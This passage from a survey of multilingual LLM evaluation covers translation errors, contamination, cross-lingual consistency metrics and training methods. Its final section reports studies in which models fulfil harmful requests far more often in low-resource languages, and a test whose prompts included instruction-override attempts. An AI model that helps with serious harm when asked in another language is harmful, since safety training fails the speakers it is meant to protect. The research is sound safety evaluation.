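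probability of a correct answer = σ(β₁T + β₂S + β₃E + C)

T is 1 if the translation contains an error and 0 otherwise. S is 1 if the English original has a flaw, and E is 1 if the model answers the English version correctly. C adjusts for the language, the dataset and the model, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Including E limits the comparison to questions with the same result in English, so a wrong answer to a question that is too hard for the model is not attributed to the translation.

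Translation errors were associated with a drop in accuracy of 6 to 8 points, depending on which model marked the errors. Among questions that the tested model solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. GPT-5.2, the most reliable of the marking models, found at least one error in 63% of questions, with an estimated drop of 6.76 points on those questions. This gives an overall loss of about 0.63 × 6.76, or 4.3 points, so a gap of that size between languages on such a test could come entirely from the translation.

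Thellmann and colleagues point out that the estimate is a correlation. A sentence that is hard to translate may also be hard to understand, even in a perfect translation. The marking was also imprecise, since GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. But removing the estimated effect of errors left the ranking of the eight models almost unchanged. Translation errors seem to lower every model's score by a similar amount, so they affect comparisons between languages much more than comparisons between models.

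Bad translations can also make a test easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) shows that translating a question and its answer options separately can give away the answer through grammatical gender, as careless translation does in Winograd schemas. The same practice also produces options that do not fit the grammar of the question. The paper finds such faults in existing translations of several well-known benchmarks, including Global-MMLU. A single test may therefore understate a model's ability in a language on some items and overstate it on others.

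### Tests written in the language

Even a flawlessly translated test covers the topics that the English test's writers chose. Lin and colleagues, who had their own story test translated from English, noted that translated tests can overstate how well models transfer skills between languages. They urged other researchers to collect questions originally written in each language.

*MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) compared local questions in 31 languages with questions translated from English. For some languages, the average score across models differed by almost 15 points between the two sets, although the ranking of the models did not change. A developer who relied on the translated questions might therefore choose the wrong languages to improve. These score differences do not conflict with the stable order of languages that Rajaee and colleagues found, because their study compared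 two translations of the same English content.

Models can score lower in English than in the local language on tasks about local culture. *CulturALL* (2026) contains tasks set in particular cultures and written in the local language. Accuracy on English translations of these tasks was 36.40%, which the paper reports as 8.08% lower than on the originals. It suggests that translation loses cultural detail. If so, translating a benchmark puts the target languages at a disadvantage, and in most benchmarks those are all the languages except English.

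Researchers can test whether translation damage explains a score gap by translating in both directions. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025) uses maths problems in Korean and English, some translated from Korean into English and others from English into Korean. GPT-4o translated the problems, and people removed inaccurate items. If a model does worse in Korean on both sets, translation damage cannot be the main cause. If it does worse in whichever language the problems were translated into, translation damage is probably the main cause.

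Questions written separately in each language may differ in difficulty, as XWinograd illustrated. The evidence that they are better than translated questions is also limited. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes an analysis of over 2,000 multilingual benchmarks, in which results on localized tests matched people's preferences among models more closely than results on translated tests did. But the analysis did not control for the models' general strength. Strong models tend to do well on every test and to please users, so localization alone may not explain the closer match.

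### Questions the model has already seen

Benchmarks are public, and developers train models on text from the web, so a model's training data may include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) looked for it in seven models and seven widely used multilingual benchmarks and found signs of it in almost every pairing of model and benchmark.

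Contamination widens a language gap if the model has memorized mainly the English version of the test. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the questions in either language, but has also memorized the English answers to half of them. In English, it gets that half right and 70% of the rest, for a score of 85%. If the memorized answers don't help in Korean, it scores 70% there, a 15-point gap even though it can solve the questions equally well in both languages. If it can use three fifths of the memorized answers in Korean too, it gets 30% of the questions from memory and solves 70% of the rest, for a score of 79%, and the gap is 6 points.

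Some contamination carries over between languages. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), researchers deliberately trained two multilingual models on translated test questions from three benchmarks. According to the summary of that work in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), models that had seen the English version of a test got inflated scores on its translations. Contamination can therefore also raise a low-resource language's score without improving the model's command of that language.

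*The State and Fate* also tests whether models recognize items from 14 multilingual datasets. GPT-4.1 wrote four versions of each sampled item with some words replaced by synonyms, and the tested model had to pick out the original. Guessing would be correct 20% of the time. Models generally recognized the original more often in English. They may have memorized more of the English questions, but they might also be better at noticing an unnatural synonym in English than in other languages.

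Confirming whether a model saw test problems in training is harder than finding signs that it did. *Understand, Solve and Translate* describes a search of the largest public collection of Korean web text and concludes that models were very unlikely to have seen its Korean problems in training. It acknowledges that no one can be certain, because many companies do not disclose their training data.

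### From a lower score to a lower ability

A lower score in one language shows that a model is less able in that language only if several premises hold. Each premise can fail independently, and each has its own controls.

| Premise | Controls that support it |
|---|---|
| The gap is larger than sampling error, and the English score at least is clearly above chance. | Enough questions; a stated margin and chance level |
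| The questions are equally hard in both languages. | Matched items; checks by native speakers; human scores in each language; translation in both directions |
| The test brings out the model's ability equally well in both. | Several prompts per language; instructions in English and in the language itself; a script that handles local number formats |
| The model has not memorized more answers in one language. | New or unpublished questions; searches of training text; recognition tests in both languages |
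| The task represents what people use the language for. | Questions written by speakers; several kinds of test |

mT5's Korean gap satisfies the first premise easily. The second is plausible but not certain, because the pairs match and professionals translated them, though sometimes inconsistently. The third fails in one respect. The model learned the paraphrase task from English examples alone, and adding machine-translated ones closed about a third of the gap. That third reflected the lack of Korean examples, and a model can lack those and still understand Korean. As for the fifth premise, PAWS-X tests only one narrow skill. The scores support the claim that mT5 was worse at this task in Korean after finetuning on English. They do not support a claim about Korean in general.

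Few published gaps meet all five conditions, but Rajaee and colleagues argue that translated tests are still worth running. They accept that machine translation is not yet fully reliable, but say that refusing to use it means giving up a chance to track progress in most languages. Without translation, there is often no test at all. In the survey behind *The State and Fate*, 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, and 56% of the entries (each being one language in one dataset) rely on translated content.

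The reply is strongest for choosing between models, since translation errors and English content changed the rankings little in the studies above. It is weaker for comparing languages, because the faults of a translated test differ from one language to the next. Even then, high scores are often more informative than low ones. Most translation errors make questions harder, so a model that scores 95% on an imperfect Yoruba translation has probably understood the questions, unless it had memorized them or the wording gave away the answers. A score of 60% could be due to the model, the translation or the prompt, and someone who reads Yoruba would have to look at the questions to find out which.

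## Whether a model gives the same answer in every language

A model can score the same in two languages and still answer many of the questions differently. Suppose it answers the same 100 yes-or-no questions in English and Korean and gets 80 right in each. Its 20 mistakes in Korean may fall on the same questions as its 20 mistakes in English, or on completely different ones.

| Where the mistakes fall | Right in both | Right only in English | Right only in Korean | Wrong in both | Same answer |
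|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same questions | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| Independently | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68% |
| Never on the same question | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60% |

The last column shows cross-lingual consistency, which is how often a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different languages, whether or not those answers are right. In the bottom row, the model's answers in the two languages contradict each other on 40 questions. In the top row, they never do, but the model gets 20 questions wrong in both languages.

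A model's agreement between two languages is the share of questions it answers the same way in both. For yes-or-no questions, agreement lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|, where a and b are the shares of correct answers in the two languages. Agreement is 100% if both scores are perfect, but it can be anywhere from 0% to 100% if both scores are 50%. Measuring it requires the same questions in each language, so it can be measured on parallel benchmarks such as PAWS-X and XCOPA but not on XWinograd, which isn't parallel.

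### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure, pairwise agreement, is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in two languages. With more languages, researchers average it over all pairs. A stricter measure is the share of questions to which the model gives the same answer in every language, which tends to fall as the number of languages grows. A model that flipped a coin for each yes-or-no answer would average 50% pairwise agreement with any number of languages, but it would give the same answer in every language on only 12.5% of questions with four languages and 1.6% with seven.

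Both measures use only the model's top answer. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza proposed a score called RankC in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2023). It compares the model's whole ranking of the candidate answers, from most to least probable. For a question with M candidates, *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) gives the formula as

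P@j = (number of candidates in the top j in both languages) / j

w_j = exp(M − j) / [exp(M − 1) + exp(M − 2) + … + exp(0)]

RankC = w₁ × P@1 + w₂ × P@2 + … + w_M × P@M

The weights w_j add up to 1 and shrink quickly down the ranking, so agreement near the top counts most. With three candidates, they are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) instead uses an ordinary rank correlation, which treats all positions alike. Suppose a model is asked in English for the capital of France and ranks Paris first, Lyon second and Marseille third. The table compares this ranking with four possible rankings in Swahili.

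| Ranking in Swahili | Same top answer | RankC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, Lyon, Marseille | yes | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Paris, Marseille, Lyon | yes | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| Lyon, Paris, Marseille | no | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Marseille, Lyon, Paris | no | 0.21 | −1.0 |

The rank correlation is the same in the two middle rows, although the top answer changes between languages in only one of them. RankC differs clearly between the two rows, but it is always above zero because the complete lists contain the same candidates. With four candidates, two unrelated rankings would score about 0.38 on average. With only two candidates, RankC is 1 if the answers match and 0.27 if they don't, so it provides no more information than pairwise agreement.

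Qi, Fernández and Bisazza designed the score to be independent of accuracy. With it, they identified some consistent language pairs that an earlier measure had rated low because the model knew few of the answers in those languages. Han and colleagues object that the order of the wrong options is often irrelevant and can distort the result, so they measure agreement on the top answer between pairs of languages.

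### The paraphrase test in seven languages

Yang and colleagues published enough detail about PAWS-X to show how much consistency can differ from accuracy. Their best model was a multilingual BERT finetuned on the English pairs and machine translations of them. Its accuracy was 93.8% in English, 90.8% in French, 90.7% in Spanish, 89.2% in German, 85.4% in Chinese, 83.9% in Korean and 83.1% in Japanese.

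These scores limit how often the model can have been right in all seven languages at once. The share cannot exceed the lowest score, and it is smallest if no two languages ever share a mistake:

highest possible: 83.1%

lowest possible: 100 − (6.2 + 9.2 + 9.3 + 10.8 + 14.6 + 16.9 + 16.1) = 16.9%

if mistakes were independent: 0.938 × 0.908 × 0.907 × 0.892 × 0.854 × 0.831 × 0.839 ≈ 41%

The true figure was 61.7%.

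| Languages with the right answer | Sentence pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 7 | 1,234 | 61.7% |
| 5 or 6 | 542 | 27.1% |
| 3 or 4 | 140 | 7.0% |
| 1 or 2 | 52 | 2.6% |
| None | 32 | 1.6% |

The model makes many of the same mistakes in different languages. It was wrong in all seven languages on 32 of 2,000 pairs. If its mistakes in each language were independent, this would happen on fewer than one pair in four million.

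Even so, the model was right in some languages and wrong in others on 734 pairs, or 36.7%. The task has only two possible answers, so the model gave the same answer in all seven languages on the remaining 63.3%. The table and the seven scores together imply that average agreement between two languages was higher, at roughly 85%.

Missing and faulty translations account for some of the disagreement. Between 54 and 156 of the 2,000 pairs have no translation in at least one language, and Yang and colleagues do not say how they counted these. If they counted a missing translation as a wrong answer, the share of pairs with language-dependent answers could be as low as 29%. They traced some of the mixed results to names that the translators rendered inconsistently. In those cases, the model was answering slightly different questions, so a different answer was not necessarily its mistake.

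### Accurate models and consistent models

Han and colleagues measured pairwise agreement across the 61 languages of MuBench. More accurate models were usually more consistent, but the two measures did not always rank models in the same order. The table shows four models' results on MultiNLI, which, like XNLI, has three possible answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 84.5% | 84.7% |
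| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 75.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 32.7% | 86.2% |

GPT-4o was less accurate than Gemma 2 but slightly more consistent, which Han and colleagues interpret as a sign that GPT-4o represents the languages in a more unified way. The smallest Gemma 3 was the most consistent of the 24 models they tested on MultiNLI, but its accuracy was at chance, so it probably gave the same answer to nearly every question in every language. High consistency is therefore informative only when accuracy is clearly above chance.

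The opposite happened on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o was much more accurate than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but its pairwise agreement was only 47.5%, compared with 73.7% for Gemma. Han and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's correct answers overlapped less across languages. The test method may also have contributed, since they compared answer probabilities for every model except GPT-4o. Even a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 64% agreement this way. It probably can't solve many graduate-level science questions in any language, but it may assign higher probabilities to options with a certain length or wording in every language.

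Han and colleagues compared pairs of languages by dividing agreement by the average accuracy in the two languages. By this measure, languages of the same family agreed most, especially Croatian and Serbian, and the pattern was similar in every model. But the division doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. On MultiNLI, the result would be about 2.6 for the smallest Gemma 3 and 1.0 for the largest Qwen2.5.

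Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, offer a better way to separate the two. They wanted to know whether a new way of prompting made answers more consistent or only more accurate, since two correct answers to a factual question agree anyway. They sorted pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong. Then they calculated how consistent the new method would be if it changed only the sizes of the groups:

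expected consistency = sum over the groups of (old method's rate of matching answers in the group) × (new method's share of answer pairs in the group)

An invented example shows how this works.

| Group | Share, old method | Matching answers, old method | Share, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50% | 100% | 65% |
| One right | 20% | 0% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 30% | 30% | 20% |

The old method's consistency is 50 + 0 + 9 = 59%, and the new method's expected consistency is 65 + 0 + 6 = 71%. If the new method's actual consistency is 77%, greater accuracy explains 12 points of the 18-point gain, and the other 6 are unexplained.

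Diskind and colleagues tested two methods on about 18,000 factual queries. They found an unexplained gain of 6 points for a method that works through a question in 13 languages and takes the most common answer. The gain was 4.3 points when the model chose one language to work in. Another model judged whether answers were correct and whether they matched.

These gains can occur without users getting more reliable facts. In the example, two right answers always match and a right and a wrong answer never do, so the unexplained 6 points must come from pairs of wrong answers, which now match 60% of the time instead of 30%. Real judgments are less clear-cut, but most of the measured gain probably also comes from wrong answers matching more often. That makes a model more predictable, which Diskind and colleagues consider valuable in itself, but users who check an answer by asking again in another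 language are less likely to notice a mistake.

### Changing only the name

When a model's answer changes with the language, the cause could be the wording of the question or the model's failure to connect a name in one language with the same name in another. To isolate the effect of the name, Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English statements such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only "Paris" with its name in one of 52 other languages. A consistent model should continue both sentences in the same way, because the place is the same. They compared the model's five most probable continuations for each, using a version of RankC.

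Consistency was lower for languages that differ from English in script or family, or whose speakers live outside Europe. Script mattered most for XLM-R and Llama 3, while mT5 and mT0 were less affected by all three differences. Larger models were only slightly more consistent. Similarly, *Evaluating Knowledge-based Cross-lingual Inconsistency in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Qi, Fernández and Bisazza had earlier found larger models to be more factually accurate in most languages but no more consistent.

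Sharing a script with English helps consistency but is not essential. Ai and colleagues compared XLM-R with XLM-V, a similar model whose vocabulary has about 900,000 tokens instead of 250,000, so its languages share fewer word fragments. XLM-V was slightly more consistent. Its consistency rose in the last layers, while XLM-R's fell. The researchers infer that XLM-V relies more on meaning than on matching spelling.

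Part of the drop may come from the mixing itself, since sentences that mix languages are unusual. But the researchers found similar patterns with French, Vietnamese and Armenian sentences, so the effect is not limited to English ones.

### Swiss votes in four languages

The Swiss government publishes the same information about each national vote in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which makes it unusually good material for testing current models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models the official summaries of 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. Barmettler set each model to give its most probable answer, which largely rules out random variation.

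| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Lowest share of "yes" answers | Highest share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 46% (Italian and Romansh) | 48% (German and French) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 46% (French) | 50% (German and Italian) |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% (German) | 52% (French) |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% (German) | 17% (French) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% (German) | 60% (French) |
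| Command A | 77.1% | 40% (Italian) | 54% (Romansh) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 54% (French) | 94% (Italian) |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% (German) | 82% (Romansh) |

GPT-5.4 changed its answer on one of 48 votes and Mistral Large on 24. With that many votes, the margin of error for a score of 50% is about 14 points, so the difference between these two models is real, but the order of the models in the middle is uncertain.

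Qwen and Grok each gave the same answer in all four languages on 83.3% of votes. If their answers in different languages were unrelated, Qwen's would all match on about 12% of votes, because it answered "yes" about half the time, and Grok's would all match on about 61%, because it nearly always answered "no". Qwen's score is therefore much stronger evidence than Grok's that the model responded to the proposals in the same way in each language.

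Llama's and Mistral's inconsistency came largely from one language each. Llama answered "yes" to 94% of proposals in Italian but to no more than 65% in any other language. Mistral answered "yes" to 82% in Romansh but to no more than 38% elsewhere. But Mistral refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and Barmettler dropped refusals from the comparison. Counting those refusals as "no" would reduce Mistral's share of "yes" answers in Romansh to about 48%, still far above the 17% in German.

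GPT-5.4, the most consistent model, may have memorized the results of the votes. Its answers in German matched the popular vote on 97.9% of proposals, and a model that has memorized the outcome can give the same answer in any language. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the popular vote on proposals voted on after a model's release, but there were few of these proposals.

The changes between languages also do not seem to reflect local opinion. German-speaking and French-speaking cantons often vote differently, but the differences between the models' German and French answers did not match how the cantons' votes differed. The test had only about a 55% chance of detecting a moderate correlation, so a weaker link is possible.

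### Methods for raising consistency

Some methods change only how a model answers. Diskind and colleagues prompted models, in the question's language, to translate the question into another language, answer it there and translate the answer back. Using English as the other language raised accuracy on their factual test from 54.6% to 66.2%. Accuracy reached 70.4% when the model first reasoned about where the fact came from and then chose a language. Taking the most common answer from 13 languages gave 72.3%, but required 13 times as many attempts. At least one of the 13 answers was right for 86.3% of questions, so the model often had the knowledge even when its most common answer was wrong.

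Other methods change the training text. Han and colleagues trained six models with 1.2 billion parameters on English and Chinese, some of them with 10 or 40 billion tokens of English text paired with its machine translation. The paired text raised accuracy and consistency, mainly benefiting Chinese. When English made up 90% of the training data, a small amount of paired text brought performance in Chinese up to that of a model trained on equal amounts of both languages. Forty billion tokens helped little more than 10 billion, perhaps because the repeated content left less room for new information. Ai and colleagues found large gains from teaching models which words correspond across languages, or from training them on sentences that mix languages. Ordinary instruction training helped much less.

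It is also possible to train a finished model to agree with itself. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, compared four approaches on the same questions:

- INCLINE leaves the model's parameters alone. While the model is answering, it shifts the internal representation of a sentence toward the one that an English sentence would produce.
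- English alignment treats the English answer as correct. If the model answers differently in another language, training makes the translated English answer more probable and the original answer less so.
- CALM does the same with the answer that is most common across languages.
- Direct consistency optimization (DCO) trains the model to rank all the candidate answers in the same order in each language, without deciding which answer is right.

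The table shows the change in RankC, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points, for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. INCLINE handles only two languages at a time, while the other methods trained on all the languages together.

| Method | Factual statements | Exam questions | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLINE | −3.2 / −2.8 | −0.1 / 0.0 | −0.3 / −0.4 |
| English alignment | +21.0 / +18.1 | +1.2 / −0.3 | −1.4 / −13.4 |
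| CALM | +2.3 / +2.1 | +2.4 / +1.2 | +0.6 / 0.0 |
| DCO | +15.6 / +15.0 | +8.9 / +2.5 | +10.1 / +5.2 |

DCO was the only method that substantially raised consistency on all three tests, and it did so for Gemma 3 and Aya as well. English alignment worked very well when the answers were names or words, but badly when they were option letters such as A or B. CALM's gains were small because the most common answer was right only 39% to 60% of the time, depending on the model and test.

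Higher consistency did not always improve accuracy. DCO raised Gemma 3's RankC on exam questions by 11.6 points but its accuracy by only 0.8. After being fitted to factual statements, INCLINE raised Aya's RankC on exam questions by 26.5 points, but accuracy fell by 27.2 points to about chance level as the model began to choose nearly the same letter every time.

The gains also carried over poorly to other tasks. Training on factual statements barely affected results on the exam questions, but DCO training on commonsense questions, which are also answered with letters, raised RankC on the exam questions by 4 to 7 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly align answers on the kind of task used in training and do not make a model's knowledge more consistent in general.

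Mathematics has produced some of the largest gains in accuracy. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had Qwen2.5 models translate 1,000 English maths problems into ten languages and solve each version 32 times. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. The reward for an answer y was

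reward(y) = log(average share of answers equal to y across all languages)

An answer that was common in every language therefore earned the highest reward, and the researchers never told the model which answers were correct. Average accuracy on MGSM, a set of translated school maths problems, rose from 33.1% to 40.9% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 55.2% to 76.9% in the 14-billion-parameter model. The weakest languages improved but stayed far behind. The larger model reached 49.6% in Swahili and 44.6% in Telugu, compared with 88.4% in English.

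Some of this improvement may come from changes in how the models write numbers. Elhady and colleagues used the benchmark's standard script to read the answers, and Peter and colleagues had found that a widely used script for this test misread French number formats and missed Bengali numerals. Training that rewards matching answers would also teach a model to write them in a form the script can read. This could help explain why the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 48.8% to 82.2% in French, a language with plenty of training text. The models also improved by smaller amounts on three other tests, so formatting on that one benchmark is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

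### When answers should differ

Questions about arithmetic or the capital of France have the same right answer in every language, but the answers to other questions depend on where the person asking lives. Qi and colleagues give the example of whether to tip after a restaurant meal. The usual answer would be yes in English but no in Japanese.

Medicine contains both kinds of question, and researchers disagree about how models should handle them. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reviews the arguments. Most multilingual medical benchmarks translate questions from one language and keep the original answers, so any difference between languages counts as an error. The reasoning is that evidence about a disease or drug does not depend on the patient's language. If a model gives sound advice in English and worse advice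 in Hindi, Hindi speakers may come to harm. One study that Bui and colleagues cite found that Chinese prompts led two models to underestimate the severity of depression compared with English ones. Requiring consistent answers would expose such failures.

The opposing argument is that medical practice varies even where the evidence is the same. Osteoporosis guidelines in the United States and the German-speaking countries both aim to identify patients at high risk of fractures. The American guideline combines bone density with a risk calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-speaking countries use a tool with about fifty variables in addition to bone density, sex and age. Recommendations for cancer screening also differ by country. Grading every answer by one standard can therefore penalize good advice. When researchers tested a chatbot for women in India against HealthBench,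 a medical benchmark with Western norms, it lost points because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States and because an answer about breastfeeding left out American federal law.

These examples support adapting answers to a place, but language is a poor guide to place. As Bui and colleagues point out, a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. A Turkish speaker in Berlin needs Germany's screening schedule, not Turkey's. If the question names the country, the answer should be the same in any language. If it doesn't, the response could be a question about which country is meant, or an answer that states which country it applies to. Answers about the Swiss votes should clearly be consistent, since all four language groups vote on the same proposal under the same law.

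Bui and colleagues also surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants chose whether the answer to a medical question should be the same in every language or should reflect the medical approaches of the culture associated with the question's language. Averaged over the three countries, 61% of language technology researchers and 54% of medical professionals chose consistency, but only 19% of anthropologists did. Among medical professionals, 65% chose consistency in Germany and 43% in the United States.

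The survey shows that the experts disagree, but not which medical questions they disagree about, because participants had to choose one position for medicine as a whole. Someone might want a model to give the same answer in every language about how a drug works but different answers about screening. Participants also could not take separate positions on the content of an answer and the way a model explains it. Bui and colleagues found no study that tested whether patients do better with consistent or adapted answers, and no benchmark that labels which kind of answer each medical question calls for.

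Training for consistency could erase differences that should remain. Qi and colleagues tested for this with GeoMLAMA, a set of questions about local facts and customs. They selected questions whose correct answers differ between English and Chinese or between English and Persian, then tested Qwen2.5 after it had trained on ordinary factual statements. Accuracy fell by at most 1.5 points, from 56.0%, and rose in Persian. On a second test, in which models answered open-ended questions about everyday life, DCO reduced accuracy more often in the other languages than in English, by up to 4.3 points.

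These losses are small, but the tests are small too, and the first has at most 100 questions per language pair. Weak transfer between tasks may also have limited the losses on local answers. A future method that made models more consistent on all kinds of questions could cause larger losses on those whose answers should differ between languages.

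## How safety behaviour varies by language

A model whose answer to a factual question depends on the language may also refuse a dangerous request in one language and fulfil it in another. Four kinds of safety behaviour matter. A model should refuse to help with serious harm, such as a violent crime. It should answer harmless requests, including ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. It should recognise abuse when people use it to screen text. It should also give accurate and relevant help, because wrong advice about a medicine can hurt someone even when the question was innocent.

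Success at one of these can hide failure at another. For example, a model never gives a harmful answer in Yoruba if it refuses every question or replies with incoherent text.

### Recognising abuse

Shliazhko and colleagues tested mGPT and XGLM on detecting hate speech in five high-resource languages. They put a statement such as "The sentence is hateful" or "The sentence is normal" before each sentence and took the most probable version as the model's answer. The table shows accuracy first with no solved examples and then with four.

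| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese | Polish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 55.1% / 50.1% | 52.1% / 50.2% | 42.3% / 51.7% | 50.0% / 51.5% | 50.2% / 50.4% |
| mGPT, 13 billion | 59.0% / 52.2% | 55.2% / 50.0% | 46.9% / 50.8% | 50.0% / 53.4% | 54.6% / 51.0% |
| XGLM, 1.7 billion | 54.8% / 51.0% | 51.8% / 48.8% | 52.3% / 49.2% | 50.0% / 46.7% | 54.5% / 51.0% |
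| XGLM, 7.5 billion | 61.7% / 51.8% | 52.4% / 51.3% | 52.3% / 51.5% | 50.0% / 51.4% | 49.0% / 52.9% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The larger XGLM did best, with 61.7% in English, but its score fell to 51.8% with four solved examples. All four models scored exactly 50.0% in Polish without examples, which suggests that they gave every sentence the same label. XGLM's average without examples was close to chance at both sizes. The paper reports 50.1%, although the scores it lists for each language average about 53%.

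The models were hardly better at telling abuse from ordinary speech in English than in other languages, so the results reflect a general lack of this skill more than a gap between languages. Both larger models scored about 59% on Winograd schemas without examples. Training on dozens of languages had thus given them some ability to resolve pronouns but, at least with this template, hardly any ability to detect abuse, which they had not been trained to do.

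Developers now often use guard models, separate programs that screen requests and answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies, several of them about guard models. One guard model, trained on 266,000 local and translated prompts for Southeast Asia, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard, a widely used guard model from Meta. Another study found that translating a text into English before classifying it worked better than multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But a filter for Singapore performed worse when it was trained on naively translated data, so translation seems more useful for passing text to a good English classifier than for producing training data.

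### Refusing harmful requests

Refusal rates once differed greatly between languages. In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues put the rate of harmful output at 1% in English and 35% in languages such as Hausa, Igbo and Javanese, though those figures probably describe older models. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a gap persists, but several of the numbers they cite are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They attribute the gap partly to training. In one study they reviewed, safety training mainly improved behaviour in languages that already had a lot of pretraining text.

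Recent open-weight models still refuse harmful requests less often in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports refusal rates in 23 languages, averaged across model families. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource group, so they still treated the two kinds of request differently, though much less reliably than in English.

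*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a smaller test of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard graded the model's answers to 75 harmful requests in each language. It found no unsafe answers in English, but between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 35 out of 375 in total. A difference of five answers in a single language could be chance (p = 0.06), but all five languages differ from English in the same direction. The result also depends on whether such a small grader can judge answers in Yoruba.

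*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but the paper doesn't identify which scores belong to which model. They used up to 699 prompts per language in English, French, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override the model's instructions, and some were harmless. An answer counted as acceptable if it was both safe and relevant, and people checked the grades.

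On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Scores in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 points of those in English. Most were slightly lower, including those in well-resourced languages such as Japanese and Mandarin. But on privacy, English scored lower than other languages, trailing the best one by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a category, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language.

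This gap is much smaller than the 44-point drop in refusals above. The two results do not conflict, because the institutes' tests included harmless prompts and counted safe answers that were not refusals. Also, none of the languages they tested had as little text available as Twi or Igbo. The exercise took place in February 2025, with a single run for most languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists only one later joint exercise by the same network, on AI agents in July 2025.

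Developers' own figures for 2026 show even smaller differences. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests overall and refused 0.06% of harmless ones. These results are weak evidence of how it behaves in Hausa or Yoruba, which have far less text available than any of the seven languages tested.

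Some evidence on newer models covers low-resource languages. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were not simply less safe in Hausa than in English. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten models in 78 low-resource languages. When a model answered a request safely in English, it answered the translated request unsafely 21.9% to 44.4% of the time, depending on the model. Poor translation partly explains which languages did worst. The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges, in its industry brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), that safety training can weaken outside English.

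### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

Some models are least safe in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 315 harmful requests in ten languages to GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. They ran each request ten times, at up to four randomness settings, which produced 1.9 million responses. They counted each combination of model and setting as a separate configuration.

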